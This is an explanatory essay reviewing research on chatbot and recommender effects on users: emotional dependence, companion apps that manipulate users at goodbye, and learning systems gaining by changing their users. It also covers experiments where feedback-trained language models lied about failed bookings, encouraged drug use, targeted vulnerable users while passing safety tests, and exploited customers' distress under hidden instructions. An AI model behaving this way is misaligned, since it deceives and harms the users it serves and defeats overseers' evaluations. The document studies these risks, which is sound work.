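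### Does using a chatbot make people worse off?

In late 2024, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied how often people use ChatGPT emotionally (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). They used software to look for signs of loneliness, dependence and affection in more than 3 million conversations, without any person reading them. They also collected 4,076 survey responses, many from unusually heavy users of voice mode.

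Most of the people studied used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small group accounted for much of the emotional conversation. Even among heavy users, only a minority thought of it as a friend. People with very high use showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less contact with others. We can't tell from this which came first, since people who are already isolated have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

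*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the same collaboration. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT by text or voice, with different instructions about how to use it. Neither the version nor the instructions had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

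That last result is again a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign the amount of use. The same problem affects a more positive finding by Phang and colleagues, that voice users did better than text users once the analysis adjusted for time spent. Participants decided how long to talk after learning which version they had, so the adjustment can reintroduce the differences between people that randomisation was meant to remove. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether they would have been better off without it.

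*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a smaller trial with 183 participants, found that companion chatbots had no significant effect on people's social health after 21 days. Neither chatbot trial was large enough to reliably detect an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a larger set of trials, with 3,534 people, that varied how much a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. The researchers did this by adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but became more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

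People went on wanting the chatbot while getting less pleasure from it, which is the closest match to the impulsive and reflective selves in the model of feeds. A company that tracked only return visits could mistake growing attachment for growing satisfaction. The moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, so a company looking for the most engaging personality might settle on one that doesn't seem especially pushy.

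Other research has mixed findings. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app, at several institutions. Loneliness fell among all participants over the semester, but slightly faster among those with the app, whose sense of belonging also improved. The effects were tiny, at 0.03 and 0.04 in standardised units. The researchers suspect that the app helped by encouraging people to do things away from the screen, such as thanking someone.

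### Apps that don't want to say goodbye

Some companion apps are much less likely to send their users elsewhere. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) reports an audit of how such apps reply when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each of six apps, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said it was leaving.

Five of the apps answered with emotional manipulation in an average of 37% of cases, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. These replies included suggestions that the user was leaving too soon, pleas, demands for an answer and hints at something interesting still to come. The sixth app, Flourish, never used emotional manipulation.

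To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion app for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The neutral reply differed slightly from the one in the first experiment.

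| Reply to the goodbye | Extra messages sent | Extra seconds spent | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

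Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer, through curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. In a sample of conversations that continued after the goodbye, three quarters of the participants said again that they wanted to leave, and an engagement metric would have counted those messages as further use.

The hint was by far the most effective reply, and it didn't make people significantly more likely to quit. Users may therefore quit over clingy replies but not over a gentler tactic that keeps them talking for longer. The participants were paid and the chatbot was unfamiliar to them, so the experiment can't show how people respond after months of such replies.

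The audit didn't cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, but they can use a milder version of the hint by ending an answer with an offer to do one more thing. Sometimes the user needs exactly that, so it is hard to tell from the number of follow-up messages whether the assistant is helping or just keeping the user in the conversation.

### What "we don't optimize for time spent" leaves open

In its help page on ads, OpenAI commits not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and promises to put user trust and experience above revenue. It doesn't define "optimize" or name an outside body that checks compliance. On a natural reading, the commitment rules out training ChatGPT to prolong conversations and choosing a new version because people spend more minutes with it. This restriction is meaningful because time spent has been one of the main targets for feeds.

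*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a system for choosing which changes to a conversational AI product to test on its users. The system learns from whether people return within six hours, and the researchers compare its predictions with changes in engagement over seven days. They state that "the optimization target is not user welfare" and that nobody should use the system to decide what to launch. An assistant could score very well on six-hour returns if people made many short visits.

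A company also has an incentive to show more ads, even if users don't spend more time with the assistant. Suppose, for simplicity, that an assistant shows an ad after every reply and earns 12 cents per ad, as in the earlier auction example. One version answers a question about dishwashers in two long replies, which take six minutes to read and earn 24 cents. Another uses four short replies, which take five minutes and earn 48 cents. A company could choose the second version for its revenue without looking at time at all. There's no evidence that OpenAI does this, but its promise about time wouldn't prevent it.

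A/B tests can introduce these pressures even when training doesn't. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeated improvements to chat models that the public was already using. Its main measures of success are how often people use the chatbot and how much they use it when they do. If a company repeatedly keeps the version that scores best on such measures, its models will drift towards higher engagement even if none of them was trained on it. OpenAI said in 2025 that it examined "usage patterns", among other things, in its own A/B tests.

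OpenAI's promise to prioritise trust may help, but much depends on how it measures trust. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted the flattering chatbot more than the critical one, so if OpenAI measures trust by surveying users, it could reward the flattery it wants to avoid.

A company can train an assistant on broader targets than retention. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a chat model trained on a combination of user behaviours, including signs of progress like those a therapist might look for, so that retention alone isn't rewarded. The researchers also monitored users for distress and would have stopped the experiment if it had risen. They acknowledge that a company could use the same method to pursue only engagement.

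### Can dissatisfied users simply leave?

There is good reason to expect assistants to do better than feeds. People often open an assistant to finish a task, so a short conversation can be a success, as a short job search was on the recruitment site Griffith worked on. A company that depends on keeping its users also has a reason to serve them well. Someone who pays for ChatGPT can cancel if it wastes their time, and people on the Free plan can switch to a rival, or turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages and features.

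This works best when users can see that the assistant has failed. If it recommends a dishwasher that doesn't fit, they will find out when it is delivered. The GPT-4o update was also bad enough that OpenAI reversed it after four days, before the company had any ad revenue to protect.

Continued use is a less reliable sign of benefit when people have few alternatives. In a six-month study, *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks and gradually moved to personal ones. They valued the help, but many kept using the chatbots despite worrying about becoming dependent or hearing only their own side of things. One had looked for a therapist but couldn't afford the $200 fee. The participants already relied on chatbots, so the study can't show how common this is,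 but their continued use was weak evidence that the chatbots were serving them well.

The threat of cancellation does the least to discourage flattery, because users may never discover the problem. Someone whose assistant talks them out of an apology doesn't see how the apology would have gone. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "honest", and a subscriber who believes that about an assistant has little reason to cancel.

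## When does a learning system gain by changing its users?

A learning system gains by changing its users when the changed users are easier to satisfy and the company trains or selects the system on results measured after the change. Flattery can raise an assistant's ratings even if what the user wants stays the same. But an assistant that people consult for months may also change what they want, which gives it another way to get a better score.

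Suppose a user asks an assistant every week for help cooking dinner from scratch. If the assistant helps directly, it satisfies the user with probability 0.7 each week (the numbers here are illustrative), because some recipes go wrong. If it instead steers the user towards ready meals, the probability is only 0.5 in the first week, because the user is reluctant. By the second week the user has accepted ready meals, which rarely go wrong, and the probability rises to 0.95.

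| | First week | Second week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct help | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Steering | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.45 |

If engineers train the assistant on one week at a time, it will learn to help directly, because that scores 0.7 in the first week and steering scores 0.5. If they train it on the two-week total, it will learn to steer, because steering totals 1.45 and direct help totals 1.40. The gap grows if the user's new taste lasts. Over ten weeks, steering totals 9.05 and direct help totals 7. In the two-week case, direct help scores higher if the engineers give the second week less than 80% of the weight of the first.

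This can happen through trial and error, even if the assistant doesn't understand people. The numbers also don't show whether the user is worse off. If the assistant had done what most of us would call good teaching, by suggesting knife-skills practice that was frustrating in the first week and useful in the second, the table could look exactly the same.

### Incentives that a training method hides

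*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in the data or users a learning system encounters that is caused by the system's own predictions or actions. A news recommender can change who its users are, for example by driving away people with moderate views, or change what a particular user clicks on. Such changes are not always bad. People install collision alarms to prevent the crashes the alarms predict, and preventing those crashes changes the data the alarms receive.

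Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if that behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is hidden if the system wouldn't learn the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. In the dinner example, the incentive to steer is present in both cases, but training on one week at a time hides it. Engineers may not realise that their training method is preventing the steering, and could reveal the incentive by changing the method for an unrelated reason, such as speed.

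To study this, the researchers built two very small tests. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays each round against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the reward in the next round by 1. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers intended the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it passes the test by defecting. Cooperating represents steering, because the learner gives up some reward now to get more later.

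Short-sighted learners almost never learn to cooperate. Each training update compares only the rewards available in the current round, so it doesn't credit cooperation with the benefit that arrives a round later.

In the other test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best prediction for each is zero, but predicting above 0.5 for one makes the other perfectly predictable next time. Ordinary learners pass this test too, by predicting values close to zero.

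Adding an outer loop, a second process that adjusts or selects the learners while they train, changed the results. The loop was population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular checks, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then slightly alters every learner's settings. In the prisoner's dilemma, a steady cooperator scores 0 at a check and a steady defector scores −0.5, so the loop copies the cooperator even though no single update favours cooperation. Learners failed more often when the population was larger or the checks were more frequent.

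Some learners failed even when the checks came after every round, so that the loop used only the current reward. Krueger and colleagues think this happens because a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the last round, which tends to put it in a better position. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, can fail in the same way without an outer loop. In three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. Setting a system to maximise only its immediate reward therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave as if future rewards didn't matter.

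Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. In the simulation, showing an article increases people's interest in its topic, and people visit more often if they like what they see. Adding population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner. It also made the user base change faster, and people's interests change both faster and more overall. The additional change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak system could pass a safety test that a stronger one would fail. Because the researchers built the shift in interests into the simulation, their result shows that an outer loop such as population-based training can enlarge the shift, but not that real feeds behave this way.

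The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through several copies of the environment. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner comes next, so the outer loop doesn't favor learners that cooperate. Context swapping reduced failures almost to the normal level in both small tests, although the rate of cooperation still reached 20% with few learners and very frequent checks. It didn't work in the news simulation.

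An assistant company could try something similar by rotating users among the versions it is comparing, so that no version keeps the users it has changed. But if one version harmed people slowly, the harm would lower every version's score, and the company could no longer tell from the test which version had caused it.

### A simulated feed that polarised its users

In some recommenders, the incentive to change users appears without an outer loop. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of steps, and both YouTube and Meta have worked on using it for recommendations. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call it "user tampering" when such a recommender changes people's opinions or interests in ways that increase their later engagement.

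User tampering is learnable if recommendations can change a person's interests and the new interests would bring the system more reward. A system exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations didn't affect people's interests. Nobody can observe what a system would have learned under that condition with real users, so the definition of exploitation is easiest to apply in a simulation.

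In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five types of user, including a "strong left" type who initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a maximum of 75%. This effect is a greatly simplified version of findings from studies in which heavy exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

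With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. After that, it showed them left-wing articles, by which time they had become more partisan. The recommender used tampering on every type of user except the centrist.

By a rough calculation, a recommender can get more clicks by changing a user's interests. If it shows a "strong left" user only left-wing articles, and the user clicks on 40% of them, it gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Suppose instead that the user clicks on only 10% of the first 15 articles, but these raise their interest in left-wing articles to the maximum, so that they click on 75% of the remaining 15. The recommender then gets 15 × 0.1 + 15 × 0.75 = 12.75 clicks.

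Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between a recommender changing its users to get more clicks and a system tampering with its own reward function. They argue that the recommender changes the person doing the clicking, while the rule that a click counts as a success stays the same. As a result, most of the remedies that researchers have designed for reward tampering don't work here. One that might work is to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's earlier interests, instead of for actual clicks. But a user who then took up politics of their own accord would keep getting a feed based on those earlier interests.

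### Penalising the wrong kind of change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking for changes in users' preferences before a company launches a recommender. The researchers train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model estimates a person's current preferences and uses them to predict the next choice. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it pick items for a simulated user, have the model predict the user's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat. This shows how the new recommender would probably change people's preferences over time.

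They then compare the result with two baselines they are willing to treat as safe: the preferences the user started with, and the preferences the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They call changes under random recommendations "natural preference shifts". For each baseline, they measure how much a person with those preferences would have valued the items the user actually chose.

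The penalised recommender maximises the sum of ordinary engagement and the two baseline values, with equal weights. These were the average scores over 1,000 simulated histories:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
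| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving people towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. Judged by their initial preferences, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender moved people in the same direction but not as far, so a short horizon only reduced the problem.

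For the long-term recommender, the penalty prevented most of the change and reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree.

The method also depends on how accurately the model estimates people's preferences. When the researchers used the learned model to evaluate the ordinary long-term recommender, it gave a total score of 8.91, but the true score was 6.33. The model still ranked the penalised version higher, which matters most for choosing between them. The researchers could calculate a true score only because the users were simulated, since nobody can observe real people's preferences. They had also deliberately chosen a setting where the recommender would gain from manipulation.

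Which changes to call safe is a value judgement, so a better model wouldn't settle it. Using people's starting preferences as the baseline penalises a system for drawing a contented reader into conspiracy theories, but also for helping a problem gambler lose interest in betting. Random recommendations aren't a neutral baseline either, because they reflect whatever people upload. The choice is even less clear for an assistant, because random answers would be useless. We could compare the user with someone who had no assistant, or with someone who had a careful human adviser, but these comparisons might lead to opposite conclusions about the same advice.

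### Which version of the person should decide?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this question more generally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob is against this, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later exposure scores 100. A system that maximises the total score, with each exposure scored by Bob's views at the time, will convert him whenever it plans for more than two steps.

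Most people would side with the original Bob. But if we replace the conspiracy theories with an exercise routine that Bob hates at first and later loves, many of us would change our minds, even though the numbers can stay the same. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that we may not be able to tell from the mathematical structure alone whether the influence is legitimate.

They compare eight objectives that an AI system could follow, and each has a serious weakness. If the system maximises approval at each moment, it has a reason to convert Bob. If it goes by the person's final opinion, it has even more freedom to influence them, because their earlier objections don't count. Training language models on human ratings usually resembles going by the final opinion, since people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

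Relying on a person's initial opinion can keep them from changing, although it seems safer. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. It can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate being one, and a system that follows his original wishes will push him to become one anyway.

The most cautious of the eight objectives allows the system to influence someone only if every version of that person would prefer the result to the system doing nothing. The two versions of Bob disagree, so the system would do nothing. The same rule would probably stop an assistant from giving a lot of useful advice, because good advice often disappoints some version of the person who asked for it.

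Shortening or lengthening the training horizon doesn't solve the problem either. Training on immediate results can leave a system with nothing to gain from long-term manipulation, but it can also encourage clickbait, which gets clicks now but loses users' trust later. A longer horizon counts that lost trust against clickbait, which Carroll and colleagues report was one reason YouTube tried it. But it also gives the system more time to benefit from influencing users, as it does with Bob.

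### Chatbots trained on simulated users

All of these examples involve recommenders or very simple learners. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

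They used four settings:

- In the therapy setting, people described a problem such as drug use and wanted encouragement to continue.
- In the booking setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error.
- In the advice setting, people were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model's reply could affect what they did.
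- In the politics setting, people asked questions that revealed their own views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged people to use drugs, agreed with extreme political views and left out the dangers of things people were considering trying. When a booking failed, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or it questioned whether the user should travel at all. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed similar results.

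The advice setting is the closest to the two-week dinner example. The user acts between one reply and the next, and the researchers made the harmful choice feel good at first, so the model got better ratings after talking someone into it. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic for most people. The therapy and politics settings had only one exchange, so the model could gain only by telling people what they already wanted to hear. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that training on ratings teaches a model to exploit people's weaknesses than that it teaches a model to change people.

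The most worrying result comes from a variation on the therapy setting in which only 2% of users were vulnerable, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rated replies sensibly. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour among the vulnerable users and treat everyone else properly. It could tell them apart because each conversation included background information about the user, such as whether they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting still appeared when the researchers removed any mention of these users' gullibility, so other differences between the groups were enough. An assistant with long-term memory would hold a great deal of such background information about its users.

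A company that checked such a model on average users would see very little wrong. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed in standard safety training, up to three quarters of the data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so it could have made the company more confident in a model that was still harmful. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in several settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of their trips, for example by mentioning the weather. This was harder for the filter to recognise as harmful.

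A language model played the users in these experiments, and real users may be less forgiving. That is a weak reason to dismiss the 2% result, though, because it requires only a small minority of real users to behave like the simulated ones.

### What a follow-up found

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable. Harmful targeting appeared again, but the effect of model size depended on the setting. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) and more in the advice and politics settings (0.81 and 0.72).

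One reason may be that the therapy setting described the vulnerable users openly, while in the other two the model had to infer what they wanted from the way they wrote. Larger models are probably better at that. In the therapy setting, larger models also found harmless replies that vulnerable users liked, for example by being warmer or more personal. Most existing safety tests did not predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy test was a good predictor in the advice setting, where models that were less sycophantic before training exploited vulnerable users less.

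Eshuijs and colleagues also used a different training method, which compares several replies to the same message. It can reinforce only replies that the model already writes fairly often, so a model that behaves well at the start has some protection. Williams and colleagues instead picked the best- and worst-rated replies from a pool of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply could get into the training data just by scoring well. Thumbs-up ratings from millions of users would be more like this large pool, so a company that trained on the highest-rated replies might lose that protection.

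The follow-up confirms the general danger but not the 2% result, since half of its users were vulnerable. Its models are also small and several years old. Newer models can exploit a user's weakness when told to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden instructions to promote an option they wouldn't otherwise have recommended. Fourteen complied, and 12 of those used a customer's distress or money troubles to promote it. The other, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, promoted the option in at most 2.1% of its replies. The models were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that they would learn to do this from user ratings, but it does suggest that most of them already have the skill.

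### Which assistant companies' training methods fit?

A training method rewards a model for changing users only if the model gets credit for what those users do later. The methods that assistant companies use, or could soon use, differ a lot in this respect.

The best-documented way for these systems to learn is retraining a shared model on user feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes companies repeatedly retraining many models on new batches of feedback. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings this way in a GPT-4o update it later withdrew. The ratings mostly reflect how people feel about a reply soon after reading it, so this method strongly rewards exploiting their existing weaknesses, as in the therapy experiments. It rewards changing what they will want next month much less directly.

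Repeated retraining can still preserve a change in users, because each new batch of data includes ratings from people the previous version influenced. Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that asking users again what they want may not help, because a user who has become a conspiracy theorist will sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories.

Learning separately for each user would tie a model much more closely to the person it affects. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could do this. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a long answer and complains. The method shows the model the complaint and calculates how likely the model would then have been to write each word of its original answer. Training makes the words that still look right more likely and the others less likely. Training this way on about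 14,000 real conversations improved several small models, and the method also continually adapted a model to individual simulated users.

Kleine Buening and colleagues say that companies typically discard the information in these conversations, so this is more a possibility than current practice. *UPSHIFT* (2026) takes a lighter approach, which uses a user's corrections to adjust the model's internal activity without changing its parameters. Both methods learn from a user's immediate reactions, so they are short-sighted in the same sense as the one-week learner. But they also do the reverse of context swapping, because the version of the model that influences a user keeps learning from that user. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning result suggests that this can be enough for a system to learn to change its users, even if the method never counts future rewards.

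A/B tests are the closest match to the outer loop, because the company keeps whichever version gets the best results. If a version changes what its users want during the test, the effect of that change counts in its results. In a two-week test of the dinner example, steering would win by 0.95 to 0.70 if the company looked only at the second week, a much bigger margin than in the two-week total. If the company measured advertising revenue instead of satisfaction, the test would favour whichever version made people readier to buy.

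The strength of this pressure depends on how many versions a company compares. In the small tests, larger populations of learners failed more often. Choosing between two carefully built releases probably creates weak selection, but an automated system that tries hundreds of small changes and keeps the best performers would create much stronger selection.

Companies can avoid some of this pressure by testing on old conversations. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) reports that AI companies replay users' past messages to a new model to predict how well it will perform. The messages are fixed, so the new model can't score better by changing the people who wrote them. The paper points out that a replay also misses any effect, good or bad, that the model would have on which tasks people bring to it later.

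The incentive to change users would be clearest in a system optimised over many sessions with the same person. Some researchers already train assistants over whole conversations. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), a simulated user starts with a goal and ends the conversation once the assistant has achieved it or clearly can't. The user's goal stays the same throughout, so the assistant gains little by trying to change it. Williams and colleagues found in 2024 that training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two. They expect manipulation to become more effective as these methods improve.

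There is little public evidence that assistant companies train their models on one person's results over weeks or months. But after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people come to regret, just as a longer horizon helps with clickbait. It would also give weight to the second week of the dinner example. If surveyed after those two weeks, the customer would report being satisfied, and the company would notice the steering only if it also checked what the customer had originally asked for.

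## How much do feeds and chatbots change what people believe and want?

In experiments lasting up to six months, changing how a feed ranks posts has shifted people's political attitudes slightly or not at all. Conversation with a chatbot has a larger immediate effect. When researchers instruct a chatbot to argue for a political position, a few minutes of conversation moves people about ten points towards that position on a 100-point scale, and more than a third of that shift can remain a month later. Giving the chatbot information about the person adds less than one point.

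Simulations can't measure how much feeds and chatbots change people, because researchers decide in advance how simulated users will respond. Even experiments on real people cover only some kinds of change. Suppose an assistant steers its user from home cooking towards ready meals. If it shows them that ready meals are more nutritious than they thought, it changes a belief. If they come to enjoy ready meals more, it has changed a taste. If it suggests one every Thursday until they order without thinking, it has created a habit. Evidence can correct a mistaken belief, but it can't show that a taste is mistaken, and people often keep habits they wish they didn't have. Most of the research is about political beliefs and attitudes, which are the easiest to ask about in a survey.

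### Turning a feed's algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Yet their political knowledge, polarisation on issues and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly during the three-month study.

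*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports another experiment from the same election, this one on echo chambers. The researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. This had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility towards opponents and belief in false claims.

Both experiments took away something people were already used to, so they couldn't measure how the algorithm affected those people when they first started using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In summer 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for seven weeks, regardless of which they had been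 using before. The table gives the effect of switching, in percentage points, compared with people who kept the same feed.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
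| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching off had no statistically significant effects. Switching on moved an overall index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. It did not affect which party people supported or how hostile they were to the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people started following those activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so these people kept seeing the activists' posts after the algorithm was off. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds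 of those who never had. If something similar had happened on Facebook before 2020, switching to a chronological feed would have come too late to reverse it.

Another possible explanation is that people who deliberately choose the chronological feed, as only 24% of participants had, may respond differently to an algorithm. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar differences, but they couldn't adjust for personality. About three times as many people took part in the test of switching the algorithm off, so sample size doesn't explain the result. The direction of the effect is specific to X in 2023, when its algorithm favoured conservative posts, and the shift came mostly from Republicans and independents.

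### Changing which posts people see

Switching between two feeds changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that made a much narrower change. A browser extension used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to political opponents, support for undemocratic practices or related attitudes. One experiment moved these posts down the feed, and the other added more of them. Each had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

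After a week, people who saw 91% fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw 23% more felt 2.5 degrees colder. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The extra posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were reading, but these feelings had faded by the final survey.

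In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which ran for up to six months, Stray and colleagues found that their five algorithms together narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. This gives no sign that a week's effect keeps adding up over months of a calmer feed, although the comparison with the one-week experiment is rough because the algorithms were different. Still, the gap in the United States has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so even this small effect would reverse two and a half years of growth.

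### Does YouTube lead people to extremes?

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a purpose-built copy of YouTube. In the first three, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Of the four recommendations, three shared the last video's political slant for some participants, and two did for the rest.

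The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The liberal share of the videos people chose fell by 12 percentage points among conservatives and rose by 6 among liberals. Opinions barely changed, and the few significant changes were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, assigning some people a series of increasingly extreme videos had no substantial effect either.

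These sessions averaged 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment but short compared with regular YouTube use. The groups' choices also differed only slightly. Each participant chose four videos, so a shift of 12 percentage points is about half a video per person. The videos could persuade, since moderates' opinions depended on whether the researchers showed them a liberal or a conservative video first. The slanted recommendations probably didn't change enough of what people watched to have much effect on their opinions.

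In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) investigated whether YouTube pushes people towards partisan videos or people seek them out. They took the viewing histories of 125 people, most of whom watched far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then continued with what the person had watched next, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations, each by a different rule.

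The accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. They persisted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts with a longer history.

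This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations, at least since the company changed them in 2019, don't usually pull viewers towards extremes. It is weaker evidence that viewers' preferences formed independently of the recommendations, because the histories came from people who already used YouTube, and their taste for partisan videos may be partly a result of earlier recommendations. Automated accounts also have no opinions, so the method can't detect an effect on what people believe.

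### Why a short trial can miss a large effect

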